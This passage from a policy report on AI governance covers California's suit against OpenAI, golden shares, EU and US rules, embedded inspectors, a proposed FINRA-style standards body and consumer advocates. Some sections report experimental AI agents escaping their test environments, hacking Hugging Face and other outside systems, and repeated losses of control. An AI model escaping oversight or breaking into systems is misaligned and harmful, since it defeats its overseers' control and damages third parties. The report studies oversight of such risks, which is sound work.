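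In May 2026, the coalition asked Bonta to revisit the deal, arguing that evidence from Musk's lawsuit showed OpenAI's leaders judging its structure by what they personally stood to gain (EyesOnOpenAI, 2026). It again asked for an independent valuation, this time before OpenAI sold shares to the public, and for a review of the Foundation's independence.

*OpenAI Report Card*, which marks the agreement's first anniversary and seems to come from the same coalition, concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". It lists OpenAI's deals with companies in which its leaders had a financial interest. One is a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all held shares. D'Angelo sits on the Foundation's safety committee. The 2025 agreement requires most of the company's directors to be independent but lets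 the company's board decide who counts as independent.

The report card is less reliable on safety staffing. It says the agreement requires the Foundation to give its safety committee enough staff and resources, but the agreement has no such clause. The closest clause requires the company to provide the services and resources the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested the state's powers more severely. Bonta announced an investigation in September and sued the Foundation and the company on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off experimental models and tested them in an environment with known flaws. It also alleges that OpenAI missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped,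 and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. OpenAI has said it is isolating its tests better and adding monitoring, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The 2025 agreement doesn't seem to have given Bonta the information he needed. OpenAI had promised his office "timely information about its operations", yet he accuses it of answering his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. He says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had told the public about 27 of these incidents.

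Bonta sued under general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which he could also use against Anthropic or Google. An attorney general can therefore challenge how a company does research even if no charity controls it. Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* (2026) reports that attorneys general from eight states had already sued OpenAI in October, mainly over the safety of young users.

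The penalties could be trivial, depending on how the court counts violations. Bonta is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the unfair competition law. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by the Foundation and one by the company, the total would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted a violation for every customer OpenAI had misled.

The court orders Bonta wants matter more. If he wins, a judge could set conditions on how OpenAI tests experimental models, a decision its own staff have made until now. Those conditions would limit research more directly than anything in the 2025 agreement, but they would come only after the harm, and perhaps after years of litigation.

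### Golden shares

A golden share gives a government power out of proportion to its stake, through a veto or a right to make appointments. Governments often create one when they privatise a state company or approve a foreign takeover. The company's charter lists the decisions that require the holder's consent.

The US government obtained a golden share in US Steel in June 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company. The law firm Cravath, citing media reports, describes it as a single share of "Class G" stock (G for gold) that the government can't sell and that brings it no money. The share lets President Trump appoint an independent director and veto several kinds of decision. According to PublicSource, these include cutting promised investment, closing or idling plants, and moving production or jobs abroad.

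The veto power belongs to Trump personally while he is president. US Steel's charter requires written consent from him or his representative, and passes the power to federal agencies only when he leaves office, according to The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’*. Trump (2025) wrote in a November letter that the share allowed the President "to oversee U.S. Steel's activities" and keep its American plants running. Two months earlier, US Steel had reportedly dropped a plan to stop processing steel at an Illinois plant after the commerce secretary warned that Trump would use his veto. The holder of a single share can therefore change a major decision without a board vote.

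The Chinese government uses small stakes in technology companies to control them more closely. In January 2023 a fund belonging to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, bought 1% of a subsidiary of the online retailer Alibaba. The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023) reports that the aim was to tighten control over content on Alibaba's video service and web browser. The subsidiary also gained a new director with the same name as a mid-level official at the regulator.

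A similar 1% stake in a subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent, came with the right to nominate one of its three directors. According to Asia Fund Managers' *China takes golden shares in Alibaba, Tencent next*, that director has a say in strategy, acquisitions and the use of profits, and some control over content. Angela Zhang, a law scholar at the University of Hong Kong, said in Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown* that such investments have also brought vetoes over important decisions.

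Two directors can normally outvote the government's one, so much of this influence probably comes from the state's power outside the boardroom. Chinese regulators had recently blocked a share sale by Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant Group, and barred the ride-hailing company DiDi from taking new customers. Executives who remember that have good reason to listen to the government's director. A government without a powerful regulator would gain much less influence from the same stake.

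The effect of a golden share in an AI laboratory would depend on which decisions it let the government veto. A share modelled on US Steel's could require the government's consent before the laboratory released a model above a certain level of capability, sold itself to a foreign buyer or moved its models abroad. These vetoes would limit a few large decisions but leave researchers free to choose their projects.

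But most of US Steel's vetoes are meant to stop the company from shrinking. The equivalent at an AI company would be a veto over pausing a training run or closing a risky research programme, and Trump, who opposed a slowdown, might well have used it. A golden share like China's, which gives the government a say over content, could also let it shape what a chatbot tells users about politics. A golden share intended for safety should therefore carry only a few vetoes and be held by an agency with published rules, so that one politician cannot use it at will.

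Politicians and executives have also discussed government ownership of shares in AI companies. Trump said in June 2026 that the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Musk's AI company, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Moon (2026) writes in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* that Altman was reportedly suggesting that leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds. As of early July, Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

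A 5% holding of ordinary shares would give the government money but very little power, since ordinary shareholders do not choose any directors at OpenAI or Anthropic. It would also give the government a financial interest in these companies growing quickly, which could conflict with its duty to regulate them.

### Rules and access before release

Regulators can set limits for every company at once, and those in Europe have the strongest powers over AI models. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order its provider to reduce a serious risk and restrict the model's sale in the EU. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of revenue for the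 first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion.

The Commission has less power over research than over products. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but it does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. The models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental, so OpenAI could argue that the exemption covers them. Even so, a company that wants to sell a model in Europe must plan for the rules while building it.

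The US government depends much more on companies' consent. An order of June 2026 provides for voluntary access to models before release. This can still be useful, since testers may find a flaw that the developer missed, and a company that sells to the government may not want to refuse. But under a voluntary scheme, officials cannot stop a release if they find something alarming, and companies have more reason to decline testing if they have something to hide.

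California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report certain safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, so the law applies to some research before models are released. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

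*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), reviews California's law after a year. It explains that the state trusts companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call the law "a critical first step", but want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

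Some of the report's contributors now work for the companies the law regulates. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the former Anthropic trustee, joined Anthropic after working on it, and one adviser is now at OpenAI. That doesn't make their analysis wrong, but it is a reason to look for other evidence on whether trusting the companies works.

According to Bonta's figures, OpenAI knew of more than 80 incidents and published 27. If that is right, disclosure left the public with a very incomplete picture. The wording of SB 53 may be part of the reason. As passed in 2025, the law counts a loss of control as reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a hack that hurts nobody might have to qualify in some other way. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked Governor Gavin Newsom to strengthen the law with shutdown controls and independent audits, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

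### Inspectors who work inside the company

Written disclosures show officials what a company chooses to record. Bank regulators see more because they keep examiners inside the largest American banks year-round. By law, examiners can see a bank's records and question its staff. Their agencies can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice and can remove executives. Examiners don't choose whom the bank lends to, though they can make some kinds of lending much less attractive.

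Anthropic cited this model in October 2026 when it gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, access much like that of its own employees. They can see research while it is under way, but their position differs from a bank examiner's in several ways:

| | Bank examiners | METR staff at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of their access | Law | The company's agreement |
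| Whom they work for | A public agency | An independent nonprofit |
| Publication | Findings are mostly confidential | METR can publish, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report |
| If they find a danger | Their agency can order changes | They can warn the company and the public |

METR's freedom to publish gives it an advantage over bank examiners. Bank customers seldom learn what examiners have found until a bank is in trouble, whereas a critical METR report could reach Claude's users and the government while there is still time to act. Examiners have the advantage when a bank ignores a warning, because their agency can force the bank to comply.

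Legal power is not enough if an agency hesitates to use it. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it collapsed in March 2023, according to the Federal Reserve. Examiners had found many of the problems, but their superiors had not made the bank fix them in time. Oversight can also weaken through regulatory capture, in which a body meant to oversee an industry comes to serve it. One way this begins is that inspectors who spend every day with a company's staff may start to see its problems as the staff do.

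METR's staff are neither officials nor consumer representatives. Voters and legislatures cannot replace them, and their expertise is in catastrophic risks, not in prices, privacy or what chatbots tell teenagers. They scrutinize Anthropic independently, but this does not give the public a say. A law could combine independent inspection with government power by guaranteeing inspectors access, letting them publish and authorizing a regulator to act on their findings.

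### The Super Intelligence Force

The newest federal body on AI has almost none of these powers. On 4 October 2026 Trump named four officials to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", named after his preferred term for artificial intelligence. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. The others are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

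Trump said the force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). That puts consumer groups on a list of people to consult, but does not entitle them to see documents, delay a decision or get a reply. AI companies are on the same list, and several had signed the President's voluntary accord the week before.

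Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the force has no statutory authority or budget. Its members can still do a good deal through their own jobs. For example, the Pentagon can decide which AI it buys, and the FTC can investigate companies and take them to court. Ferguson is the only one of the four whose agency has consumer protection as a main part of its work.

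He also has conflicting duties, because the FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over AI agents that escaped from tests, while the force is supposed to coordinate with AI companies and keep America ahead. When the housing secretary sat on Freddie Mac's board, the housing department held back from regulating the company. The FTC has not held back so far. Ten days after Trump announced the force, the FTC served OpenAI and Anthropic with formal demands for documents on their safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. A consumer group with evidence of harm would probably achieve more by taking it to the FTC's investigators or a state attorney general than by raising it at a meeting with the force.

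## Industry standards bodies with public members

The companies in an industry can also set up and pay for their own regulator. A self-regulatory organisation writes rules for its members and punishes those who break them, sometimes supervised by a government agency. The main proposals for an AI version are modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA gives the public more board seats than the industry, so its history is a reasonable test of whether outsiders can change how an industry regulates itself.

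### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private nonprofit company, formed in 2007 from two older self-regulators. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe it as funded by the industry and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency responsible for financial markets. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 brokers. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so expulsion usually puts a firm out of business.

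FINRA's member firms pay it fees that rise with their revenue, staff and trading. FINRA also collects fines, but it limits how it spends them so that it doesn't come to depend on the income.

The law requires only that one or more members of FINRA's board represent investors and the companies that issue shares, but FINRA's by-laws require public governors to outnumber industry governors. The board usually has 22 members: 11 public governors, ten from the industry and the chief executive. The public governors therefore hold half the votes, so they can block a proposal if they vote together but can't pass one alone.

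Brokerage firms elect seven of the ten industry governors, with seats set aside for small, medium-sized and large firms. Investors have no vote, and the board itself appoints the public governors on the advice of its nominating committee. The only requirement for being a "public" governor is to have no significant business ties to a broker, so public governors need not be consumer advocates. Eileen Murray, a public governor who became the board's chair in 2020, had been co-chief executive of Bridgewater, one of the world's largest hedge funds.

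FINRA's staff draft a rule, usually with advice from committees of brokers, and the board votes on it. FINRA then files it with the SEC, which asks for public comments and must approve most rules before they take effect. The SEC's review of a contested rule can take up to 240 days. The SEC can also change or delete an existing FINRA rule on its own initiative.

FINRA's examiners inspect firms, and its lawyers bring cases before panels that normally consist of a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. A panel can fine, suspend or permanently expel a firm or broker. In 2021 the trading app Robinhood agreed to pay about $70 million in fines and compensation, a record for FINRA. Anyone who loses can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, which can cancel or reduce the penalty, and finally to a federal court.

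In 2024 a federal appeals court made the SEC's role more important when it stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought a private body probably couldn't hold that much power on its own. If Congress gave an AI standards body the power to keep a model off the market, developers could raise the same objection.

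### What the public seats have changed

No study seems to have isolated the effect of FINRA's public governors. Doing so would be hard because American brokers have no second regulator of the same kind to compare FINRA with.

The closest thing to a before-and-after test comes from Nasdaq in the 1990s. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices ending in an odd eighth of a dollar. This kept the gap between the dealers' buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more and suggested that they were colluding. In 1996 the SEC concluded that the dealers' self-regulator, FINRA's main predecessor, had been too close to them to enforce its own rules. The settlement required the self-regulator to give at least half of its board seats to people from outside the industry and to spend an extra $100 million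 on policing over five years.

The public members' seats came at the same time as the money and new SEC trading rules, so nobody can say which of them cleaned up the market. Publicity alone had a considerable effect. Dealers in several of the largest shares started quoting odd eighths within days of newspapers reporting the economists' finding, two years before the settlement.

Medical boards offer a better comparison because every American state has at least one. They license and discipline doctors, and many include members of the public. Law and Hansen (2010), in *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline*, compared the boards over the period 1993 to 2003. Boards that were larger, had more staff or were more independent of the state government disciplined doctors more often, but public oversight made no apparent difference to how often boards disciplined doctors.

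*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) presents a theoretical model in which an industry's own regulator investigates less and punishes more lightly than customers would like, because its members bear the penalties. If a government agency can also investigate, the regulator becomes stricter, but only enough to keep the agency from doing so. The model assumes that members control the regulator, so it does not show how much difference a public majority would make.

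Public governors have not made FINRA strict. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) found in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* that 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Many who lost their jobs found new ones in the same industry. But FINRA does publish brokers' disciplinary records, which made this research possible and which any investor can look up. AI companies have no equivalent, and a public register of incidents might do more for users than a few board seats for public members.

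All this evidence is indirect, but it suggests that staff, money and a credible threat of government intervention matter more than who sits on the board. The AI bodies differ most from FINRA in the threat they face.

### The Partnership on AI

AI companies first shared a board with outsiders in 2016, when Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft launched the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that would do research and recommend good practice. Each company took one of the ten seats, and the other five went to academics and nonprofits, according to TIME's *Google, Facebook and More Join Forces for Ethical AI*. Apple joined in January 2017 and the board grew to 12, still evenly split. The outside members included Carol Rose, who ran the Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, and Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI, then still a nonprofit.

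No leading AI company has a board as balanced as that one. But that board governed only the partnership, whose members could ignore its recommendations. The partnership also did not intend to lobby governments for rules that would bind its members.

Access Now, an international digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020. It wrote that it had not found that the partnership changed the companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society regularly. It also thought that groups like itself had a shrinking role there. By then it was campaigning for a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, which an organisation with many technology companies as members was unlikely to support.

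Other advocacy groups stayed, so they presumably found the discussions useful. Still, Access Now's complaint fits what Arnstein had observed on city boards half a century earlier. Outsiders held half the seats on the industry body and got a good hearing, but they gained little else because the body had no power over its members.

### Hassabis's federally overseen body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an American standards body modelled on FINRA. The federal government would oversee it, and industry would provide most of its funding.

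The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above its thresholds would count as "frontier-class", whether its developer was American or foreign and its code open or closed. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tried to deceive people or get around its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier-class models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt.

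One clause would give the body power over research as well as products, allowing it to coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the situation became serious enough. FINRA, which polices brokers' conduct, has no comparable power over how fast its industry grows.

Hassabis wanted the board to include independent technical experts and representatives of developers of open-source models. He did not mention seats for consumers or the general public. He wrote that questions about values and the economy "cannot and should not be left to technologists alone", but he treated these as separate from technical testing, even though setting a pass mark is itself a judgement about acceptable risk.

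Two days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei broadly agreed on outside testing before release and on a single system that could limit access to dangerous models.

Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The fullest account of what happened next is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the technology news site The Information. According to 李, the White House had drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator, but it stalled after Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of Nvidia objected. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

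### The White House accord

What the President and the companies signed on 29 September 2026 was much looser. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists six company signatories: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia. They agreed that companies building the most advanced models should have four layers of control:

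1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. They should also stop it from breaking into other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

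The fourth layer gives independent directors a specific job and direct access to the auditors, so they would no longer depend on the chief executive for bad news. It doesn't change who chooses them, and a company could meet this condition without appointing any officials or consumer advocates.

The accord carries no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei described it as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. The accord leaves open the possibility of future laws.

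A public promise can still have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission has often treated companies that broke their own privacy policies as deceiving their customers, and it could try the same argument against companies that break the accord. But most of the accord's terms are so general that a company could usually claim to have met them.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Meanwhile, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had carried on without the government. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with the other two on a body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They plan to call it the Standards Authority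 for Frontier AI. They do not appear to have launched it by early December.

The authority would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for how developers report safety incidents, specify how companies should carry out promises they have already made, and certify independent auditors. It would also set the benchmarks for deciding which models need evaluation. The working group had not settled whether the authority should run tests itself. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this work, but some members doubted that it had enough resources.

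The group has discussed several people for chief executive, chair and other posts, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump; and the investor David Friedberg. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who is on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The list was preliminary, since the group had not approached some of the people on it.

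Three of the four possible leaders once worked for a government, and none of the six candidates is known as a consumer advocate. The possible advisers would also have conflicts of interest. Barnes's organisation evaluates models for AI companies, and the authority would certify such evaluators. Christiano's seat at OpenAI might force him to recuse himself from much of the authority's work, as it already does in his government job.

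Meta and many open-source developers are not expected to be in the first round of evaluations. They could still come under the authority's standards later if their models became capable enough, and would then face rules their competitors had written. How a company would become a member was undecided in September.

### The AI bodies compared with FINRA

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | White House accord | Planned Standards Authority |
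|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public seats | More public than industry governors | Independent experts and open-source developers, with no consumer seat mentioned | Independent directors at each company | None announced |
| Government backstop | The SEC approves rules and reviews penalties | Federal oversight | None | None |
| Power to punish | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Could eventually keep a model out of the US market | None | Not set out |
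| Right of appeal | To a FINRA council, the SEC and the courts | Not specified | Not needed, as there are no penalties | None announced |

The planned authority resembles FINRA mainly in its funding and technical tasks. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the companies modeled it on FINRA but have not explained how they would enforce anything.

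The most important power the authority lacks is compulsory membership. A broker who dislikes FINRA's rules has to leave the business, but an AI company that dislikes the authority's rules could leave the authority and keep operating. The authority could publicize the departure, and some customers might refuse to buy from a company without its approval, but that is a much weaker threat. A public majority on the board would not solve this, because if it wrote stricter rules than the industry wanted, members might leave.

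The lack of an appeals process looks less serious because the authority cannot punish anyone. That would change if the government or large customers began to require its certificate. A start-up that was refused certification would then need a way to appeal, and so might members of the public who thought the authority had certified a dangerous model. FINRA lets brokers appeal penalties but does not let investors appeal a penalty for being too light.

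Federal supervision would fix some of these problems but create a new one. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, points out that the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* left the SEC and every other federal agency except the Federal Reserve answerable to the White House. A federal agency supervising Hassabis's body would therefore have answered to a president who was threatening companies that slowed down, and the agency could have vetoed the slowdown that Hassabis wanted the body to be able to coordinate.

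### Speed and inside knowledge

Supporters of company-led standards argue that governments are too slow and know too little. Hassabis wants the tests updated about every three months. The SEC alone can take longer than that to review a contested FINRA rule, and Congress has not yet passed a binding law on the safety of advanced models.

Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley who has written a book on how companies govern themselves, makes the best case that the companies have relevant knowledge. DeepMind consulted more than 30 outside experts before it released AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Microsoft has internally reviewed more than 1,900 cases of sensitive uses since 2019, and one review led it to refuse to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. He argues that the European Union's AI Act was largely copied from procedures that companies already had. He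 thinks the companies still lack a written standard and independent auditors to check that each has followed it.

His examples show that companies can build serious safeguards, but not how often those safeguards hold when they become expensive. According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the White House accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, similarly accuses developers across the industry of backsliding on their safety commitments over the past year. The group wants developers' expertise to inform the rules, but wants a government authority to set and enforce them.

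The companies have not moved especially quickly either. Nearly five months after Hassabis published his plan, they had a working group and a provisional name. In that time, the European Commission gained the power to fine them.

### Protection for the companies that write the rules

Rivals suspect that the leading companies want rules that suit themselves. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails and said the dispute was over "who writes them". Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) describes a similar fear about the federal order of June 2026, after only a handful of companies attended a briefing on how it would work. Smaller and open-source developers worried that such frameworks would entrench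 the biggest firms' closed models.

Hassabis's exemption for less capable models solves part of this problem, because a small start-up would pay nothing. The danger is greater for a company about to catch up with the leaders, because the leaders would help decide where the threshold lies and what happens above it. Rules that sound reasonable can also exclude a competitor unintentionally. A company that runs its model on its own computers can comply with a requirement to monitor the model after release and withdraw it if necessary, but an open-source developer cannot, because other people already have copies.

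North Carolina's dental board had eight members: six practising dentists elected by other dentists, one hygienist and one consumer appointed by the governor. After dentists complained that shops and salons were whitening teeth at low prices, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop. The consumer member did not prevent this. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the board was not immune from competition law, because practising dentists controlled it and the state did not actively supervise it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would have no state supervision, so they could be sued under competition law if they agreed to delay models or to withhold approval from a rival's.

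The suspicion doesn't explain everything, because the chiefs of Meta and Nvidia, both large companies, opposed a standards body that might have protected established firms. They also had commercial reasons, since Nvidia sells chips to all the competing AI developers and Meta is trying to catch up with the leading ones. Rules that every leading company liked would probably be too weak, so we should expect some opposition from large firms.

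Accounting offers a way to keep the industry's money and expertise while taking away its control. Gadinis recounts that professional bodies founded the International Accounting Standards Committee in 1973 and ran it as a club for a quarter of a century. The SEC then refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed. In 2001 the standard-setters became full-time, gave up their positions at firms and began drawing salaries from a separate foundation. A group of securities regulators gained a veto over appointments in 2009. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

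The accountants gave up control because a regulator had something they wanted. The European Commission or California could bargain with the Standards Authority similarly, by accepting its certificates as evidence of compliance only if people independent of the three companies set its standards. Either could also add conditions that the accountants never had to meet, such as reserving seats for consumer organisations and letting the public challenge certificates.

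## Seats, rights and money for consumer advocates

To challenge a safety certificate, an organisation has to see the evidence behind it and employ someone who understands that evidence. The consumer advocates with the best evidence of success are those who contest electricity prices in American states. They have no seat on the commissions that set the prices, but the law gives them access to documents, a hearing, a right of appeal and a budget. People who advise on AI more often have a seat but few of these other things.

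### What an advocate needs

Someone other than the company should choose the advocate, because a company is unlikely to pick its harshest critics. The advocate also needs access to the documents early enough to read them, and staff who can tell whether their technical claims are true.

A right to be heard should give advocates a chance to speak, an answer to their arguments from the people making the decision, and an appeal if they don't get one. The Eyes on OpenAI coalition, for example, got a hearing from California's attorney general but can't enforce the agreement he reached.

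Finally, advocates need funding that continues when they annoy powerful people. A levy on the industry helps, but a legislature can still cut their budget. In 2011 Ohio's legislature cut the budget of the state's utility advocate by about half, even though the money came from utilities, not general taxes.

### How utility advocates lower profits

Most American electric utilities have a local monopoly on at least part of their business, so a state commission decides what they can charge. When a utility's costs rise, it usually asks for a rate review. The commissioners hold hearings and then decide which costs and investments customers must pay for, what percentage profit shareholders may earn on the money they have invested (the return on equity), and how to divide the bill between households and businesses.

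Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013), in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*, count 33 states that have created publicly funded advocates to argue for customers in these reviews. The governor appoints the head of the office in 15 states, the attorney general in seven, and the other 11 use different methods, such as appointment by a legislative committee. NCEP (2022), whose broader definition includes nonprofit advocates, finds only five states with none.

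Advocates have a right to all the evidence a utility files in a rate case. They can call their own expert witnesses, challenge the utility's figures and appeal to the state courts. The commissioners can reject the advocates' arguments but can't ignore them, because a court can overturn a decision that has no reasonable basis in the evidence.

In 2006, for example, the utility Commonwealth Edison asked the Illinois utility commission for an extra $337 million a year and a return on equity of 11%. The state's Citizens Utility Board hired an expert who used another valuation method and argued for a much lower return. The commission allowed 10.045%, slightly less than the 10.19% its own staff had recommended, though it did not adopt the board's figure. The board also persuaded the commission to reject some of the utility's claimed expenses.

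To find out whether this was typical, Fremeth and colleagues studied all 1,349 major rate reviews of electric utilities between 1980 and 2007. They controlled for fixed differences between states, so the estimates depend largely on what changed within a state when it created an advocate. They also controlled for factors that changed over time, such as interest rates, fuel prices and which party ran the state.

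Utilities mostly choose when to ask for a review, so a simple comparison can understate what an advocate achieved. If the advocate deters utilities that expect a bad result, the reviews that still take place will look unusually good for utilities. The researchers therefore estimated how likely each utility was to have a review in each year and used this to correct their estimate of the profits that commissions allowed.

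They found that:

- Utilities were 14 percentage points less likely to have a review in a given year if their state had an advocate.
- Commissions in states with an advocate allowed a return on equity about 0.45 percentage points lower. The average return over the period was 13.5%.
- Household prices were lower compared with business prices. For an average household, this was worth about $42 a year, or 3.6% of its electricity bill.

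The average utility in 2007 had $1.75 billion of shareholders' equity, so cutting the return on that equity by 0.45 percentage points cost it $7.9 million a year, or 3.7% of its operating income. The average advocate's office had a budget of $1–2 million in 2009 and 10 to 15 staff. Customers of one average utility would have gained several times what the office cost, but this lowered each household's bill by only $6.12 a year. Most of what households gained came from businesses paying a larger share.

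The household estimate is the least reliable of the three because it covers only 1990 to 2007, when just three states created an advocate. The profit estimate has a similar but smaller problem. Sixteen states created an advocate after 1980, but seven of them did so in 1981, so those seven have only one earlier year for comparison.

A state might also create an advocate because voters have turned against utilities, and those voters might push the commission to be stricter too. Fremeth and colleagues tried to address this by using the presence of a state ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, to predict which states would have an advocate. An ombudsman takes no part in rate cases, so any link with lower profits should come through the advocate. This method gave a larger effect, 0.83 percentage points. It is not fully convincing, because a state that likes to protect citizens might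 have an ombudsman, an advocate and strict commissioners.

Even so, this evidence is much better than any for consumer seats on boards. It covers hundreds of decisions with a clear financial result, and the Illinois case shows how an advocate can achieve that result without a vote.

Public money seems to matter as well as the right to take part. Ontario had no public advocate in 2016, but its energy board let consumer groups argue in hearings. The board paid their expenses and professional fees from a levy on utilities, according to *Consumer Advocacy in Ontario's Energy Sector*, an article in *Energy Regulation Quarterly*. An Ivey Business School policy brief with the same title (2016) found that organisations of large industrial and commercial customers dominated consumer representation there. Funding any group that takes part tends to help those that are already well organised, so households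 probably need their own advocacy office.

### A consumer's vote on drug committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often asks a committee of outside experts for advice before deciding whether companies may sell a new medicine. Urfalino and Costa write that a drug committee normally has 11 members, including one consumer representative and one drug industry representative. Every member can vote except the industry representative. On the FDA's panels for medical devices, the consumer representative cannot vote either.

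The FDA asks consumer and public interest organisations to recommend candidates for the consumer seats on its advisory committees, but makes the final choice itself. According to Citeline's *Advisory Committee Consumer Reps Often Fail To Represent Consumer Interests*, public interest groups have complained that many of these seats are empty or held by people with ties to universities, industry or patient groups. A patient group may want a drug approved quickly while a consumer organisation worries more about side effects and price, so a member of one can't always represent the other.

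No study seems to have isolated how consumer representatives vote or whether they change other members' minds. Researchers have studied whole committees. One study of 376 votes between 2008 and 2015, reported by BioWorld, found that the FDA followed the committee's recommendation 78% of the time. The FDA would often have reached the same view alone, so this figure doesn't show how many decisions the committees changed.

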